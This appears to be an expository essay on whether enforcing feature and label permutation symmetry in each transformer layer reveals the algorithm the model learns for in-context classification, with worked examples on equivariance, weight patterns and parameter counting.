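# Can symmetry reveal the algorithm a transformer learns for classification?

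## In-context classification and the question of which algorithm is learned

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, called tokens, in a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention passes information between tokens. Transformers underlie today's large language models, and one of their more surprising abilities is in-context learning. Given a few solved examples in its input (the prompt), a trained transformer can often solve a new case of the same kind without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, measured this ability across 42 benchmarks, typically with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. The paper emphasized that the improvement involved no gradient updates, the small corrections to the weights by which networks ordinarily learn.

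In-context classification is in-context learning where the answer is a category. Suppose a prompt contains three labelled points in the plane: (2, 1) in class A, (1, 3) in class B and (3, −1) in class A. Asked to classify (1, 2), most people would answer B. Some would notice that the second coordinate is larger than the first only in class B, while others would choose B because (1, 3) is the closest example. The answer alone doesn't reveal which method a person used, and the same is true for a transformer.

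### The task

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, study the problem on synthetic data. For every prompt they draw $K$ hidden vectors $w_1, \ldots, w_K$ of length one, pointing in uniformly random directions in $d$-dimensional space. They then draw $n+1$ points from a standard Gaussian distribution, so that each coordinate is an independent bell-curve draw with mean zero and variance one. A point belongs to the class whose hidden vector it aligns with most:

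$$c_i = \arg\max_{k} \langle w_k, x_i \rangle,$$

where $\langle \cdot, \cdot \rangle$ is the dot product. The prompt contains $n$ of the points with their classes (the context examples) and one point without (the query). The hidden vectors never appear in it, and the next prompt has new ones. Memorizing a boundary during training is therefore useless, and the network has to work each one out from the examples.

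The border between two classes $a$ and $b$ is the flat surface through the origin where $\langle w_a - w_b, x \rangle = 0$. Many guarantees for classifiers rely on a margin, an empty strip between the data and the border. This task has no margin, so points can fall arbitrarily close to the border, and two nearly identical points can have different labels. A finite set of examples then leaves the exact position of the border uncertain, so even an ideal method gets some queries wrong.

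The main experiments use three classes, seven features and 64 context examples. Training runs for 20,000 steps of 8,192 newly drawn prompts each, about 164 million prompts in total, and penalizes the model more when it gives the query's correct class less probability. Lutz and colleagues trained models with one, two and five layers and compared them with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard methods that run an optimizer to fit a new linear classifier to each prompt's examples. The transformers apply a fixed sequence of matrix operations instead, yet they were competitive with both methods and improved with depth.

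### From prompt to prediction

Each point enters the model as a row of numbers, first its $d$ features and then $K$ entries for its label. The label is one-hot, meaning a 1 in the position of the point's class and 0 elsewhere. The query's class is unknown, so its label entries are all zero. With A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), the prompt from the opening example becomes

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

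In the main experiments the matrix has 65 rows and 10 columns. After the last layer, the entries that replaced the query's zeros serve as class scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

Every layer has four trained matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_P$ (for query, key, value and projection), but they enter the calculation only through two products:

$$W_{QK,\ell} = \frac{W_{Q,\ell} W_{K,\ell}^\top}{\sqrt{d+K}}, \qquad W_{VP,\ell} = W_{V,\ell} W_{P,\ell}.$$

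Layer $\ell$ then transforms the matrix of tokens as follows:

$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \sigma\!\left(Z_\ell W_{QK,\ell} Z_\ell^\top + M\right) Z_\ell W_{VP,\ell}.$$

It is easier to follow for a single token. Write $z_i$ for row $i$. The layer first computes a score $s_{ij} = z_i W_{QK} z_j^\top$ between token $i$ and every token $j$ that it may attend to. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one,

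$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},$$

and the token receives the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}\, z_j W_{VP}$. Thus $W_{QK}$ determines which tokens attend to which, and $W_{VP}$ determines what they pick up. The layer adds the result to the old row instead of overwriting it, an arrangement that engineers call a skip connection.

The mask matrix $M$ is zero except in its last column, which corresponds to the query and is filled with $-\infty$. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, no token, including the query itself, attends to the query. The context examples attend to one another in both directions, and the query attends only to them. The context rows therefore pass through the same states whatever the query is.

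An example with invented weights shows how such a layer can classify. Let $W_{QK}$ have a 1 in each of the two diagonal positions for features and zeros elsewhere, so that the score is the dot product of two points' features. Let $W_{VP}$ copy only the label entries. The query (1, 2) then has scores 4, 7 and 1 with the three examples, and the softmax weights are about 0.05, 0.95 and 0.002. The query's label entries move from (0, 0) to roughly (0.05, 0.95), so the prediction is B. With these matrices, one layer takes a vote among the examples in which those more similar to the query count for more.

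Transformers used in practice have several attention heads per layer, normalization steps, and sub-networks (multilayer perceptrons) between the attention operations. Lutz and colleagues leave these out to keep the mechanism identifiable. They keep the softmax, whereas most earlier work that recovered a complete algorithm from a transformer used linear attention, which has no softmax.

### What can change without changing the problem

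Nothing in the task depends on which feature comes first or which class bears the name A. The mathematical language for this is that of groups. A group of transformations contains the transformation that does nothing, the reverse of each of its members, and the combined effect of any two members in succession. The six ways of renaming three classes form a group, and so do the 5,040 ways of ordering seven coordinates. A group acts on prompts if each member $g$ turns any prompt $p$ into another prompt, written $g \cdot p$, and if combining two members has the same effect as applying them in turn. A function $F$ from prompts to answers is invariant if

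$$F(g \cdot p) = F(p),$$

and equivariant if

$$F(g \cdot p) = g \cdot F(p).$$

Invariance means that the answer stays put when the prompt changes, equivariance that it changes in the corresponding way.

The matrix above shows the task's symmetries. Shuffling its first three rows reorders the examples and leaves the correct answer at B. Swapping the two feature columns for all four points also leaves it at B, because the hidden vectors' coordinates swap too and the dot products that define the classes don't change. The correct answer is therefore invariant under both operations. Swapping the two label columns exchanges the names A and B, which changes the correct answer to A, so the answer is equivariant under the renaming of classes.

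These are facts about correct answers, and a model may not conform to them. With attention, the order of the examples does not affect the query's prediction, whatever the model's parameters, because the equations do not encode a token's position apart from the mask on the query. If two context rows swap places, their scores and attention weights move with them, so every token receives the same weighted sum as before and the prediction does not change.

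There is no such guarantee for features and labels. As Lutz and colleagues point out, standard training does not enforce symmetry under permutations of either. If $W_{QK}$ in the hand calculation had a 2 instead of a 1 in the first diagonal position, the first feature would count double, and the query's score with the example (1, 3) would be 8. After swapping the feature columns, the score would be 13, although the problem is the same.

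An ordinary model that performs well on the training prompts should still make nearly symmetric predictions, because those prompts favor no feature and no class. But a later layer can compensate for an imbalance in an earlier one, so symmetry in the whole network is little evidence of symmetry in any single layer, and the weights can look irregular even when the predictions are regular.

The features are symmetric under rotations as well as permutations. A rotation $R$ preserves every dot product, $\langle Rw, Rx \rangle = \langle w, x \rangle$, and leaves the distributions of the Gaussian points and the uniformly random directions unchanged. One could therefore require a model on this task to respect many more symmetries than the coordinate permutations that Lutz and colleagues use.

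### Function, procedure and encoding

Lutz and colleagues ask, "What algorithm is the model running at inference time?" Here, "algorithm" can mean the input-output function, the step-by-step procedure that computes it, or the encoding of that procedure in a particular set of weights. Much of the difficulty in judging their answer comes from treating evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

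Two algorithms can produce the same outputs through different steps, as mergesort and quicksort do when sorting the list 5, 2, 8, 1. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves to get 2, 5 and 1, 8, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Quicksort picks a pivot, say 5, puts the smaller numbers 2 and 1 before it and the larger number 8 after it, then sorts each group the same way. Both end with 1, 2, 5, 8, and they agree on every other list of numbers, so only their intermediate states can tell them apart. After its first pass, quicksort has put the 5 in its final place, while mergesort doesn't guarantee this for any number at a comparable stage.

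Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, describes a hierarchy in which many programs implement one algorithm and many algorithms compute one function. In his example, two programmers each write their own mergesort, producing different programs for the same algorithm. Cognitive scientists use a similar scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, which separates the problem a system solves from the representations and steps it uses, and both of these from their physical realization. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to neural networks, where the physical level consists of weights and units.

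Different weights can encode the same procedure in a transformer. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $R$ and $W_K$ by the transpose of $R$'s inverse changes the numbers in both matrices, but their product $W_{QK}$ stays the same, and so does everything that any token receives. Working with the products removes this ambiguity, but others may remain. Lutz and colleagues give the example of a transformer that carries out gradient descent, the standard method of improving a classifier by small steps, while storing its intermediate results in a coordinate system that rotates from layer to layer. Its predictions would be correct, but its internal states would look disordered. Their own architecture leaves less room for this than the example suggests, because the skip connection carries each row forward in its old coordinates.

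Each layer's two products have 100 entries each, so a five-layer model has 1,000 numbers, few enough to compute its prediction on paper. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the record of such a computation the "straightforward explanation". Every network has one for every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network produces the output it does, but it is rarely illuminating. Someone who had followed every multiplication for one prompt would still be unable to say whether the model was comparing the query with similar examples, adjusting a boundary step by step, or doing something else.

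Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise definition captures when two computations follow the same algorithm, although programmers use the notion without trouble. One of their examples is how Blass alphabetizes exam papers. He divides the pile into small stacks, sorts each by insertion (placing papers one at a time where they belong), and merges the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds a single paper, and insertion sort if one stack holds the whole pile. Small changes in stack size lead gradually from one to the other, so there is no obvious point at which one algorithm ends and another begins. They conclude that sameness depends on the purpose of the comparison. A difference in speed or memory may matter a great deal to someone who has to run a program, but a mathematician who wants the idea for a proof may ignore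 it.

For transformers, a claim about "the same algorithm" needs a stated standard. The weakest standard is that two models make the same predictions. A stricter one would require them to pass through corresponding intermediate states, or to react in the same way when an experimenter alters those states.

The most common hypothesis about in-context learning has been that transformers simulate a general-purpose optimizer, usually gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues consider this misleading for classification. They train a second model with features and labels randomly permuted inside every layer, which makes its weights much more regular, and extract a short update rule from those weights. They present this rule as the procedure of the ordinary model too. Can a task's symmetries be used to infer the procedure a network runs from its weights?

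## Enforcing symmetry inside every layer

Lutz and colleagues train a second transformer with the same architecture and task as the ordinary one, but during training every attention layer operates on coordinates in a random order.

### The random permutations

For each prompt and each layer, they draw one random order for the seven feature columns and another for the three label columns. A permutation matrix $P_\ell$ holds both orders in separate blocks, so features and labels never mix. The layer then takes four steps:

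1. Reorder the columns of the current state, giving $Z_\ell P_\ell$. All rows get the same order, so the points remain comparable.
2. Apply attention to the reordered matrix, using the layer's ordinary weights.
3. Put the columns of the result back in their original order by multiplying with $P_\ell^\top$.
4. Add the result to the original $Z_\ell$, which the skip connection has carried past the layer.

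As a formula, this is

$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^\top, \qquad P_\ell \text{ uniformly random}.$$

Seven features and three classes allow 5,040 × 6 = 30,240 combined orders. A five-layer model draws 40,960 orders in every training step, one per layer for each of 8,192 prompts.

Random permutations make the scores noisy in the layer described earlier, which counts the first feature double. The query's score with the example (1, 3) is 8 in about half of the passes and 13 in the rest, although the problem hasn't changed. If both features count equally, the score is 7 in either order, so training can remove this source of noise by making the two weights equal.

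A fixed permutation would have no such effect. Substituting $ZP$ into the attention equation shows that a permuted layer with weights $W_{QK}$ and $W_{VP}$ computes exactly what an ordinary layer computes with

$$P\,W_{QK}\,P^\top \quad \text{and} \quad P\,W_{VP}\,P^\top.$$

These matrices contain the same numbers in different positions, so a network could cancel a fixed permutation by storing its weights in a different order. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* that this correspondence also holds during training. The gradients are reordered in the same way as the weights, so two runs that start as reordered copies of each other remain so. With random initial weights, the reordered start is as likely as the original.

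When the order changes with every prompt, no single rearrangement can undo it. The layer's output doesn't depend on the order drawn if both weight products commute with every permutation $P$, meaning that $P W P^\top = W$ for each product $W$. Other weights generally make the output vary. Training minimizes the average loss over random orders, which discourages such weights but doesn't rule them out. Lutz and colleagues report that the trained weights approximately commute with the permutations, so the reordering is unnecessary after training and they omit it at evaluation. The symmetrized model they test is therefore an ordinary transformer whose weights, and hence layers, are only approximately symmetric.

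It matters that each layer gets its own permutation. If all layers shared one, multiplying the update by $P$ would give

$$Z_{\ell+1}P = Z_\ell P + \mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P),$$

which is an ordinary transformer running on a reordered prompt. Reordered prompts are exactly as likely as the originals in this task, so a shared permutation would leave training as it was. All of the added pressure comes from the mismatch between layers.

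Lutz and colleagues train both models the same way, with the task sizes, depths and number of steps given earlier. They use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001. Every weight starts at a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, a narrower range than usual, which they found makes training more stable. They use no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or other regularization, and average over five runs unless they state otherwise.

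Lutz and colleagues train the symmetrized model from its own random weights. It uses nothing from a trained unconstrained model, although the word "symmetrization" and the description of the constraint as a "structural denoiser" can suggest that it is a cleaned-up version of one. Any claim that the two models run the same procedure therefore needs evidence from comparing them.

### A symmetric network with asymmetric layers

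A network with two coordinates could double the first coordinate in its first layer and halve it again in its second. The first layer would turn the input (3, 5) into (6, 5), and the second would turn it back into (3, 5). Since this network returns every input unchanged, swapping the input coordinates swaps the outputs, so the network as a whole is equivariant.

The first layer, which doubles the first number, is not symmetric under the swap. It turns (3, 5) into (6, 5), which becomes (5, 6) when swapped, but it turns the swapped input (5, 3) into (10, 3). The halving layer breaks the symmetry in the same way. A skip connection alone does not rule out such a pair of layers, because a layer can double a number by adding it to itself and halve it by subtracting half.

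Permuting each layer independently at random would disrupt this network. If only the first layer works in swapped order, it doubles the 5, the next layer halves the 3, and the output is (1.5, 10). If only the second layer does, the output is (6, 2.5). Training would penalize both errors, even though the original network computes a perfectly symmetric function. Averaging each layer's weights over the two orders would also change the function. One layer would multiply both coordinates by 1.5 and the other would multiply them by 0.75, so the network would multiply every input by 1.125.

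These layers are still symmetric in a weaker sense. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) call a network layerwise equivariant if a suitable transformation, of any form, exists for each intermediate state. In the example, the rule $(u, v) \mapsto (2v, u/2)$ works. It sends (6, 5) to (10, 3), which is the first layer's output for the swapped input, and the second layer then turns (10, 3) into the swapped output (5, 3). The method of Lutz and colleagues encourages a stricter condition, equivariance under plain permutations in every layer, which these layers do not meet.

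### Augmentation, averaging and weight tying

There are more familiar ways to make a network respect a symmetry, and they differ in whether they affect individual layers. Data augmentation changes only the training data, by replacing each prompt $p$ and answer $c$ with a randomly transformed pair. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{p,c}\big[\,\mathrm{loss}(F(g\cdot p),\, g\cdot c)\,\big].$$

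For in-context classification, augmenting the unconstrained model's training data with transformed prompts would be the same as ordinary training, because the generator already produces all transformed versions of a prompt with equal probability.

Averaging over the group changes the prediction instead:

$$\bar F(p) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\cdot F(g\cdot p).$$

The averaged function is exactly equivariant for any $F$, but each prediction here would take 30,240 runs of the network, and the weights inside $F$ would be no easier to read. Averaging many networks trained with data augmentation can also produce equivariance, although augmentation does not make the individual networks equivariant, according to *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024).

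Weight tying directly restricts each layer to matrices with $P W P^\top = W$ by using one trainable number for all entries that a permutation can exchange. Every layer is therefore exactly equivariant from the first training step. Random permutations push the weights towards the same set of matrices but do not require them to be in it, so in that case regular weights result from training rather than from the model's definition.

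Most research on these methods concerns accuracy. *Data Augmentation vs. Equivariant Networks* (2022), for example, derives error bounds for forecasting physical systems and finds that strictly equivariant networks can outperform augmentation. When the symmetry holds only approximately, approximately equivariant networks can do better than both. Lutz and colleagues impose symmetry mainly to make the weights readable, so each method's effect on the layers is more relevant here than its accuracy.

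*Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) showed that, under certain conditions, augmentation and weight tying have the same equivariant stationary points, where training would stop. Some of these points are stable with tied weights but unstable with augmentation, so a small disturbance can move the augmented network away from them. Augmentation may therefore preserve symmetric layers without making asymmetric layers more symmetric.

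*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) proves that a strong enough penalty on the asymmetric part of the weights provides the missing pull toward symmetric weights. Nordenfors and Flinth also trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, starting close to weights that were equivariant under quarter turns. With a very weak penalty, the networks trained with augmentation drifted away from symmetric weights. With a penalty 10,000 times larger, the augmented networks stayed close, while those without augmentation still drifted considerably.

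No coordinate is special in the unconstrained transformer's training data, so on average the gradient would keep symmetric layers symmetric. But the transformer's random initial weights are not symmetric, and training on this data does not necessarily make them so.

### When trained networks become layerwise equivariant

Networks often develop symmetric layers without being forced to. Bökman and Kahl proved that if a two-layer network with invertible square weight matrices and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is equivariant as a whole, then each layer is equivariant too. The transformation between the layers can only reorder units and rescale them by positive factors. Other networks can be equivariant as a whole without being equivariant layer by layer. For example, if the first layer passes on only the first coordinate and the second multiplies it by zero, the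 output is always zero and therefore symmetric, but no transformation of the single number between the layers makes the first layer equivariant. Deleting the useless weight fixes this.

For convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, they conjectured that most networks trained on mirror-symmetric data end up close to layerwise equivariant. To test this, they mirrored a trained network's filters and reordered its channels (the separate outputs of the filters) to match the original as well as possible. Then they averaged the two sets of weights. If every layer is equivariant, the merged network should be as accurate as the original. They trained 18 to 24 usable networks of each type on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes:

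| Training | Accuracy | Difference between outputs for an image and its mirror image | Relative accuracy lost by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Augmentation with mirrored images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| Augmentation and a penalty on the difference | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| Symmetry built into each layer | 89.9% | near 0 | 0.1% |

The penalty applies only to the final output, yet the layers become almost as symmetric as those with built-in symmetry. Augmentation has a much smaller effect. In ResNet50, a larger network, the same penalty reduced the merging loss on ImageNet from 3.8% to 0.5%. But four ResNet50 models trained without labels had merging losses between 8% and 17%, even though their training methods encourage similar outputs for mirrored images.

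Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) give a more general result in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. They call a network's parameters identifiable if any other parameters that compute the same function differ from them only by transformations of the intermediate states that the next layer undoes. If an equivariant network's parameters are identifiable, possibly after removing inactive or duplicate parts, then each of its layers must also be equivariant under some transformation of each intermediate state.

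The theorem doesn't resolve the question for the transformers of Lutz and colleagues, because it doesn't cover skip connections and identifiability remains an open problem for deep networks with softmax attention. It also doesn't specify which transformations act on the intermediate states or how training produces them. An extension to these transformers might still yield something like the modified swap in the doubling example, where the plain permutation fails.

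How well a single layer reveals a symmetry can depend on the network's activation function. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce CIFAR10 images, with a penalty for treating mirrored images differently, and tested whether a linear map could predict how mirroring changes the internal state. After the first layer, the typical relative error was 0.03 in a network with tanh and 0.40 in one with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. After the next linear step, the GELU network's error fell to 0.11. Pairs of GELU units with opposite weights can combine to pass their input on unchanged, but this takes two linear steps, so examining one layer at a time can miss a symmetry that two layers carry out together.

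The kind of symmetry can also change with depth. *SEIS* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring internal states, measured how ordinary image classifiers respond to small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. The equivariance score was about 0.95 in early layers and fell in later ones, while the invariance score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Early layers preserve an object's position, which later layers increasingly discard. Applying random permutations at every layer, by contrast, imposes a single form of symmetry on the whole network.

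If an unconstrained transformer has irregular weights, its layers may therefore still be symmetric in other internal coordinates, or they may not be symmetric in any.

### The premises of the inference

The argument from the symmetrized model to the unconstrained one has five premises:

1. Renaming features or classes changes the correct answer only in the corresponding way.
2. The unconstrained model computes a function that approximately respects these symmetries.
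3. *The assumption behind layerwise enforcement:* the unconstrained model's procedure does not need to break symmetry internally. It has an equivalent form in which every layer commutes with the plain permutations.
4. Training with random permutations finds this form, and not a different procedure for the same task.
5. The update rule extracted from the symmetrized weights accurately describes what the symmetrized model does.

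If all five hold, the extracted rule describes the unconstrained model's procedure, up to a change of internal coordinates.

The construction of the task guarantees premise 1, and one can test premise 2 by permuting prompts and comparing predictions. For premise 4, Lutz and colleagues rely on how closely the two models match in their predictions and in their sensitivity to the input. But premise 3 doesn't follow from the symmetry of either the task or the learned function.

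Finding the largest of three class scores is a simple case where it fails. One procedure compares A with B, keeps the larger score, and compares that with C. The result doesn't depend on the names of the classes, but the first step treats C differently. Scores of (5, 1, 2) and (1, 5, 2) both become (5, 2) after this step. If we first swap the scores of A and C, they become (2, 5) and (5, 1). No transformation can turn (5, 2) into both of these pairs, so unlike the doubling layer, this step isn't equivariant in any coordinates.

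The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues allows this because the procedure is not identifiable. Comparing B and C first gives the same maximum, but the intermediate states contain different information. Independent permutations in every layer would prevent a network from keeping to either order. It might instead learn to compare all three scores at once and produce identical outputs. A rule extracted from that network would describe it correctly but would not describe the original network.

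There is no evidence that the transformers of Lutz and colleagues run such a tournament, but small networks can benefit from breaking symmetry. Bökman and Kahl give the example of images where an important feature always appears in several orientations. A small network can use fewer units by detecting only one orientation, and its answers on those images will still be symmetric. Lutz and colleagues describe their method as best suited to mechanisms that commute with permutations, and leave open whether and when transformers need to break symmetry. On their task, the symmetrized model is as accurate as the unconstrained one, so good performance doesn't require symmetry breaking. The unconstrained model may still break symmetry, though.

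## How much of the weight pattern follows from symmetry alone

Lutz and colleagues display the weight products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{VP}$ as heat maps. The unconstrained model's maps show little visible structure. In the symmetrized model the entries of each matrix fall into four groups, and giving every entry in a group the same value leaves the accuracy essentially unchanged. One group is the diagonal of the feature block, another is the diagonal of the label block, and a third is the rest of the label block. Everything else is close to zero. As a formula,

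$$W \approx \begin{bmatrix} \alpha I_d & 0 \\ 0 & \gamma\,(I_K + \delta\,\mathbf{1}_K\mathbf{1}_K^\top) \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $I_d$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}_K\mathbf{1}_K^\top$ is the $K \times K$ matrix of ones. Each layer has its own values of $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ in $W_{QK}$, and its own values of $\alpha'$, $\gamma'$ and $\delta'$ in $W_{VP}$.

The trained value of $\delta$ is about $-1/K$. When $\delta$ is exactly $-1/K$, the matrix in brackets subtracts the average of a label vector's entries from each entry, so with three classes (1, 0, 0) becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Lutz and colleagues call this centering and fix $\delta$ at $-1/K$ in their final version, which leaves two numbers per matrix and reduces the 1,000 entries of a five-layer model to 20 numbers.

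Such a large compression may be strong evidence that the method has uncovered an algorithm, but it is weaker evidence if many other algorithms would have produced the same pattern.

### Matrices that commute with the symmetries

Lutz and colleagues point out that matrices $W$ with this pattern commute with the permutations $P$, so $PWP^\top = W$. They don't work out which other matrices commute with them, but the calculation is short.

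Multiplying by $P$ and $P^\top$ moves the entries of $W$ to new positions. The matrix stays the same under all permutations only if any two entries that can trade places are equal. In the feature block, a diagonal entry can move to any other diagonal position, and an off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position, but the two kinds never mix. The feature block therefore has two free numbers, and so does the label block, for the same reason. Each entry in the upper right block links one feature with one class. Since features and classes permute independently, all 21 of these entries can trade places and must be equal. The same goes for the lower left block. That makes six free numbers:

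$$W = \begin{bmatrix} a\,I_d + b\,\mathbf{1}_d\mathbf{1}_d^\top & e\,\mathbf{1}_d\mathbf{1}_K^\top \\ f\,\mathbf{1}_K\mathbf{1}_d^\top & c\,I_K + g\,\mathbf{1}_K\mathbf{1}_K^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

(This is a different property from the one usually meant by a "symmetric matrix", whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ equals the one in row $j$, column $i$. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, trace that kind of symmetry to bidirectional training.)

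The reported pattern has three numbers rather than six because $b$, $e$ and $f$ are zero. Permutations alone don't require this, but rotations do, and the task is symmetric under rotations of the features even though the training method doesn't enforce them. A half turn in the plane of features 1 and 3 reverses the sign of both features and leaves the others unchanged. The entry that links feature 1 with feature 2 therefore changes sign, as does every entry that links feature 1 with a class. For the matrix to stay the same, these entries must be zero. Half turns in other planes do the same for the remaining features, and quarter turns make the diagonal entries equal. The feature block is then a multiple of the identity, the two blocks between features and labels are zero, and the label block still has two numbers.

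| Requirement on each matrix | Free numbers per matrix | Free numbers in a five-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| Commutes with feature and label permutations | 6 | 60 |
| Commutes with feature rotations and label permutations | 3 | 30 |
| As above, with $\delta = -1/K$ | 2 | 20 |

Symmetry alone accounts for the reduction from 1,000 numbers to 30. It also explains why four groups of entries are enough. The six-number family would need six groups, but three of its values are zero, so they share one group.

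The zeros are still a finding, because random permutations would have allowed a model with nonzero $b$, $e$ or $f$, and training produced a model that also respects rotations. But every algorithm that respects rotations and renamed classes in each layer has the same zeros, so they can't distinguish between these algorithms.

### Why a symmetric loss can have asymmetric minima

The task's symmetries alone don't guarantee that ordinary training will produce the same pattern. Suppose we replace every weight product $W$, in all layers of a trained model, with $RWR^\top$ for the same rotation $R$. The new model processes a rotated prompt exactly as the old one processed the original. Rotated prompts are equally likely, so both models have the same average loss even if their weights differ.

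The symmetry of the loss shows only that applying the symmetry to a good solution gives an equally good one. For example, the function $E(u) = (u^2-1)^2$ doesn't change when $u$ changes sign, yet its minima are at 1 and −1, which are mirror images of each other. The only point that is its own mirror image, $u = 0$, is a local maximum. Training a network on a symmetric loss can likewise end at an asymmetric solution whose rotated copies would have been just as good.

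If the loss had a unique minimum, that minimum would be symmetric, because it would have to equal all of its rotated copies. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), some minimum would be symmetric, because averaging a minimum with its rotated copies cannot increase a convex loss. The loss of a deep softmax transformer is not convex, so this second guarantee does not apply.

The starting weights also matter, because the average gradient keeps symmetric weights symmetric but does not necessarily make random weights symmetric. In a related result, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that, for a broad class of synthetic tasks, the training of attention models can be confined to a low-dimensional set of weights.

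With a single layer, a symmetric function implies the reported pattern, at least for the weights that influence the prediction. Lutz and colleagues don't make this argument, but it can be derived from their equations by considering two special kinds of prompt.

If the context contains 64 copies of one point $x$ in class $c$, the query receives the row for $(x, c)$ multiplied by $W_{VP}$, whatever the attention weights are, because they sum to one. The contribution of $x$ to the class scores is linear, so rotating $x$ to $-x$ reverses its sign. If rotating the prompt never changes the class probabilities, this contribution must therefore favor no class. If renaming the classes only permutes the probabilities in the same way, the label block must treat all classes alike, so it is a multiple of the identity, apart from constants that raise all class scores equally.

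If the examples are 32 copies each of two different points, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from different classes, the prediction fixes the ratio of the attention weights on the two points, provided that labels have any influence on the output. This ratio depends only on the difference between the points' scores. It stays the same under every rotation only if that difference is $\alpha\langle x, x_1 - x_2\rangle$, where $x$ is the query. The feature block of $W_{QK}$ is therefore $\alpha I_d$, and no other entries affect the query's attention.

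This argument fails with more than one layer, because one layer can undo an asymmetry in another. If an unconstrained one-layer model makes symmetric predictions after ordinary training, its effective weights should show the pattern even without random permutations. Irregularities that affect the internal computation but leave the output symmetric should appear only with two or more layers.

### Weights that do not affect the prediction

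Part of the irregularity in the unconstrained model may have no effect. The ambiguity described earlier for $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which also applies to $W_V$ and $W_P$, cannot explain the irregular heat maps, because the heat maps show only the product of each pair.

The rotating internal coordinates that Lutz and colleagues give as an example cannot arise exactly in their architecture. Because of the skip connection, a layer can rotate the query only by adding the difference between the rotated and original versions. A quarter turn takes the query (1, 2) to (−2, 1), which requires adding (−3, −1). For the query (10, 20), the layer must add (−30, −10). But the query can't attend to itself, so it receives only a weighted average of the context rows, multiplied by a fixed matrix. For a given set of context examples, the size of that average is bounded however long the query is, while the required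 correction grows without limit. A layer could still approximate a rotation for queries of moderate length. The example is therefore a poor guide to why these particular weights look irregular, though it may apply to other architectures.

The last layer is a clearer case, because the prediction comes from the query's three label entries and the features this layer writes are never used. Seven of the ten columns of the last $W_{VP}$ write features, so 70 of its 100 entries have no effect. Of the remaining 30, one per row is redundant, because adding the same number to all three label entries in a row changes all class scores equally. That leaves 20 independent numbers that affect the probabilities.

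Training does not push the unread entries toward a regular pattern. The columns of $W_P$ that write features in the last layer receive no gradient, and without weight decay they keep their random initial values. Their product with $W_V$ still changes, because the label columns also use $W_V$. Random permutations don't make these entries regular, since they never mix features with labels and the feature columns remain unread. The last layer's $\alpha'$ therefore has no effect on the prediction in the symmetrized model either.

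In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) train one-layer transformers to predict numbers instead of classes. They mark the weights that cannot affect the answer with an asterisk and describe only the others. They also note that training still updates the marked weights.

Unread entries explain only a small part of the disorder, since the last $W_{VP}$ is one of ten matrices in a five-layer model. Later layers read the features that earlier layers write, so irregularities in the earlier layers need another explanation, such as compensation between layers or small departures from symmetry in the function itself.

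### The centering coefficient

One of the numbers in the reported pattern also appears to have no effect. Write $t_i$ for the sum of token $i$'s label entries. In the three-number pattern, the labels contribute

$$\gamma\,\langle y_i, y_j\rangle + \gamma\,\delta\, t_i\, t_j$$

to the score between tokens $i$ and $j$. Every context example starts with a one-hot label, so $t_j = 1$ for all of them. The term with $\delta$ is then the same for every example that token $i$ can attend to, and the softmax cancels any amount that all scores share.

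Suppose $\gamma = 3$. Without centering, two examples of the same class get a label score of 3, and two examples of different classes get 0. With centering, the scores are 2 and −1. The difference is 3 either way, so with equal features a same-class example gets about 20 times the weight of a different-class one.

The argument also applies to deeper layers. Each token receives a weighted average of label vectors that all have the same sum, so the sums remain equal across the context examples after every update. The coefficient $\delta'$ in $W_{VP}$ adds the same number to every label entry of every token. This number cancels in later attention scores, and adding it to all the final class scores doesn't change the probabilities. If $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$ stay fixed, replacing the trained $\delta$ and $\delta'$ with $-1/K$ should therefore change no predicted probability.

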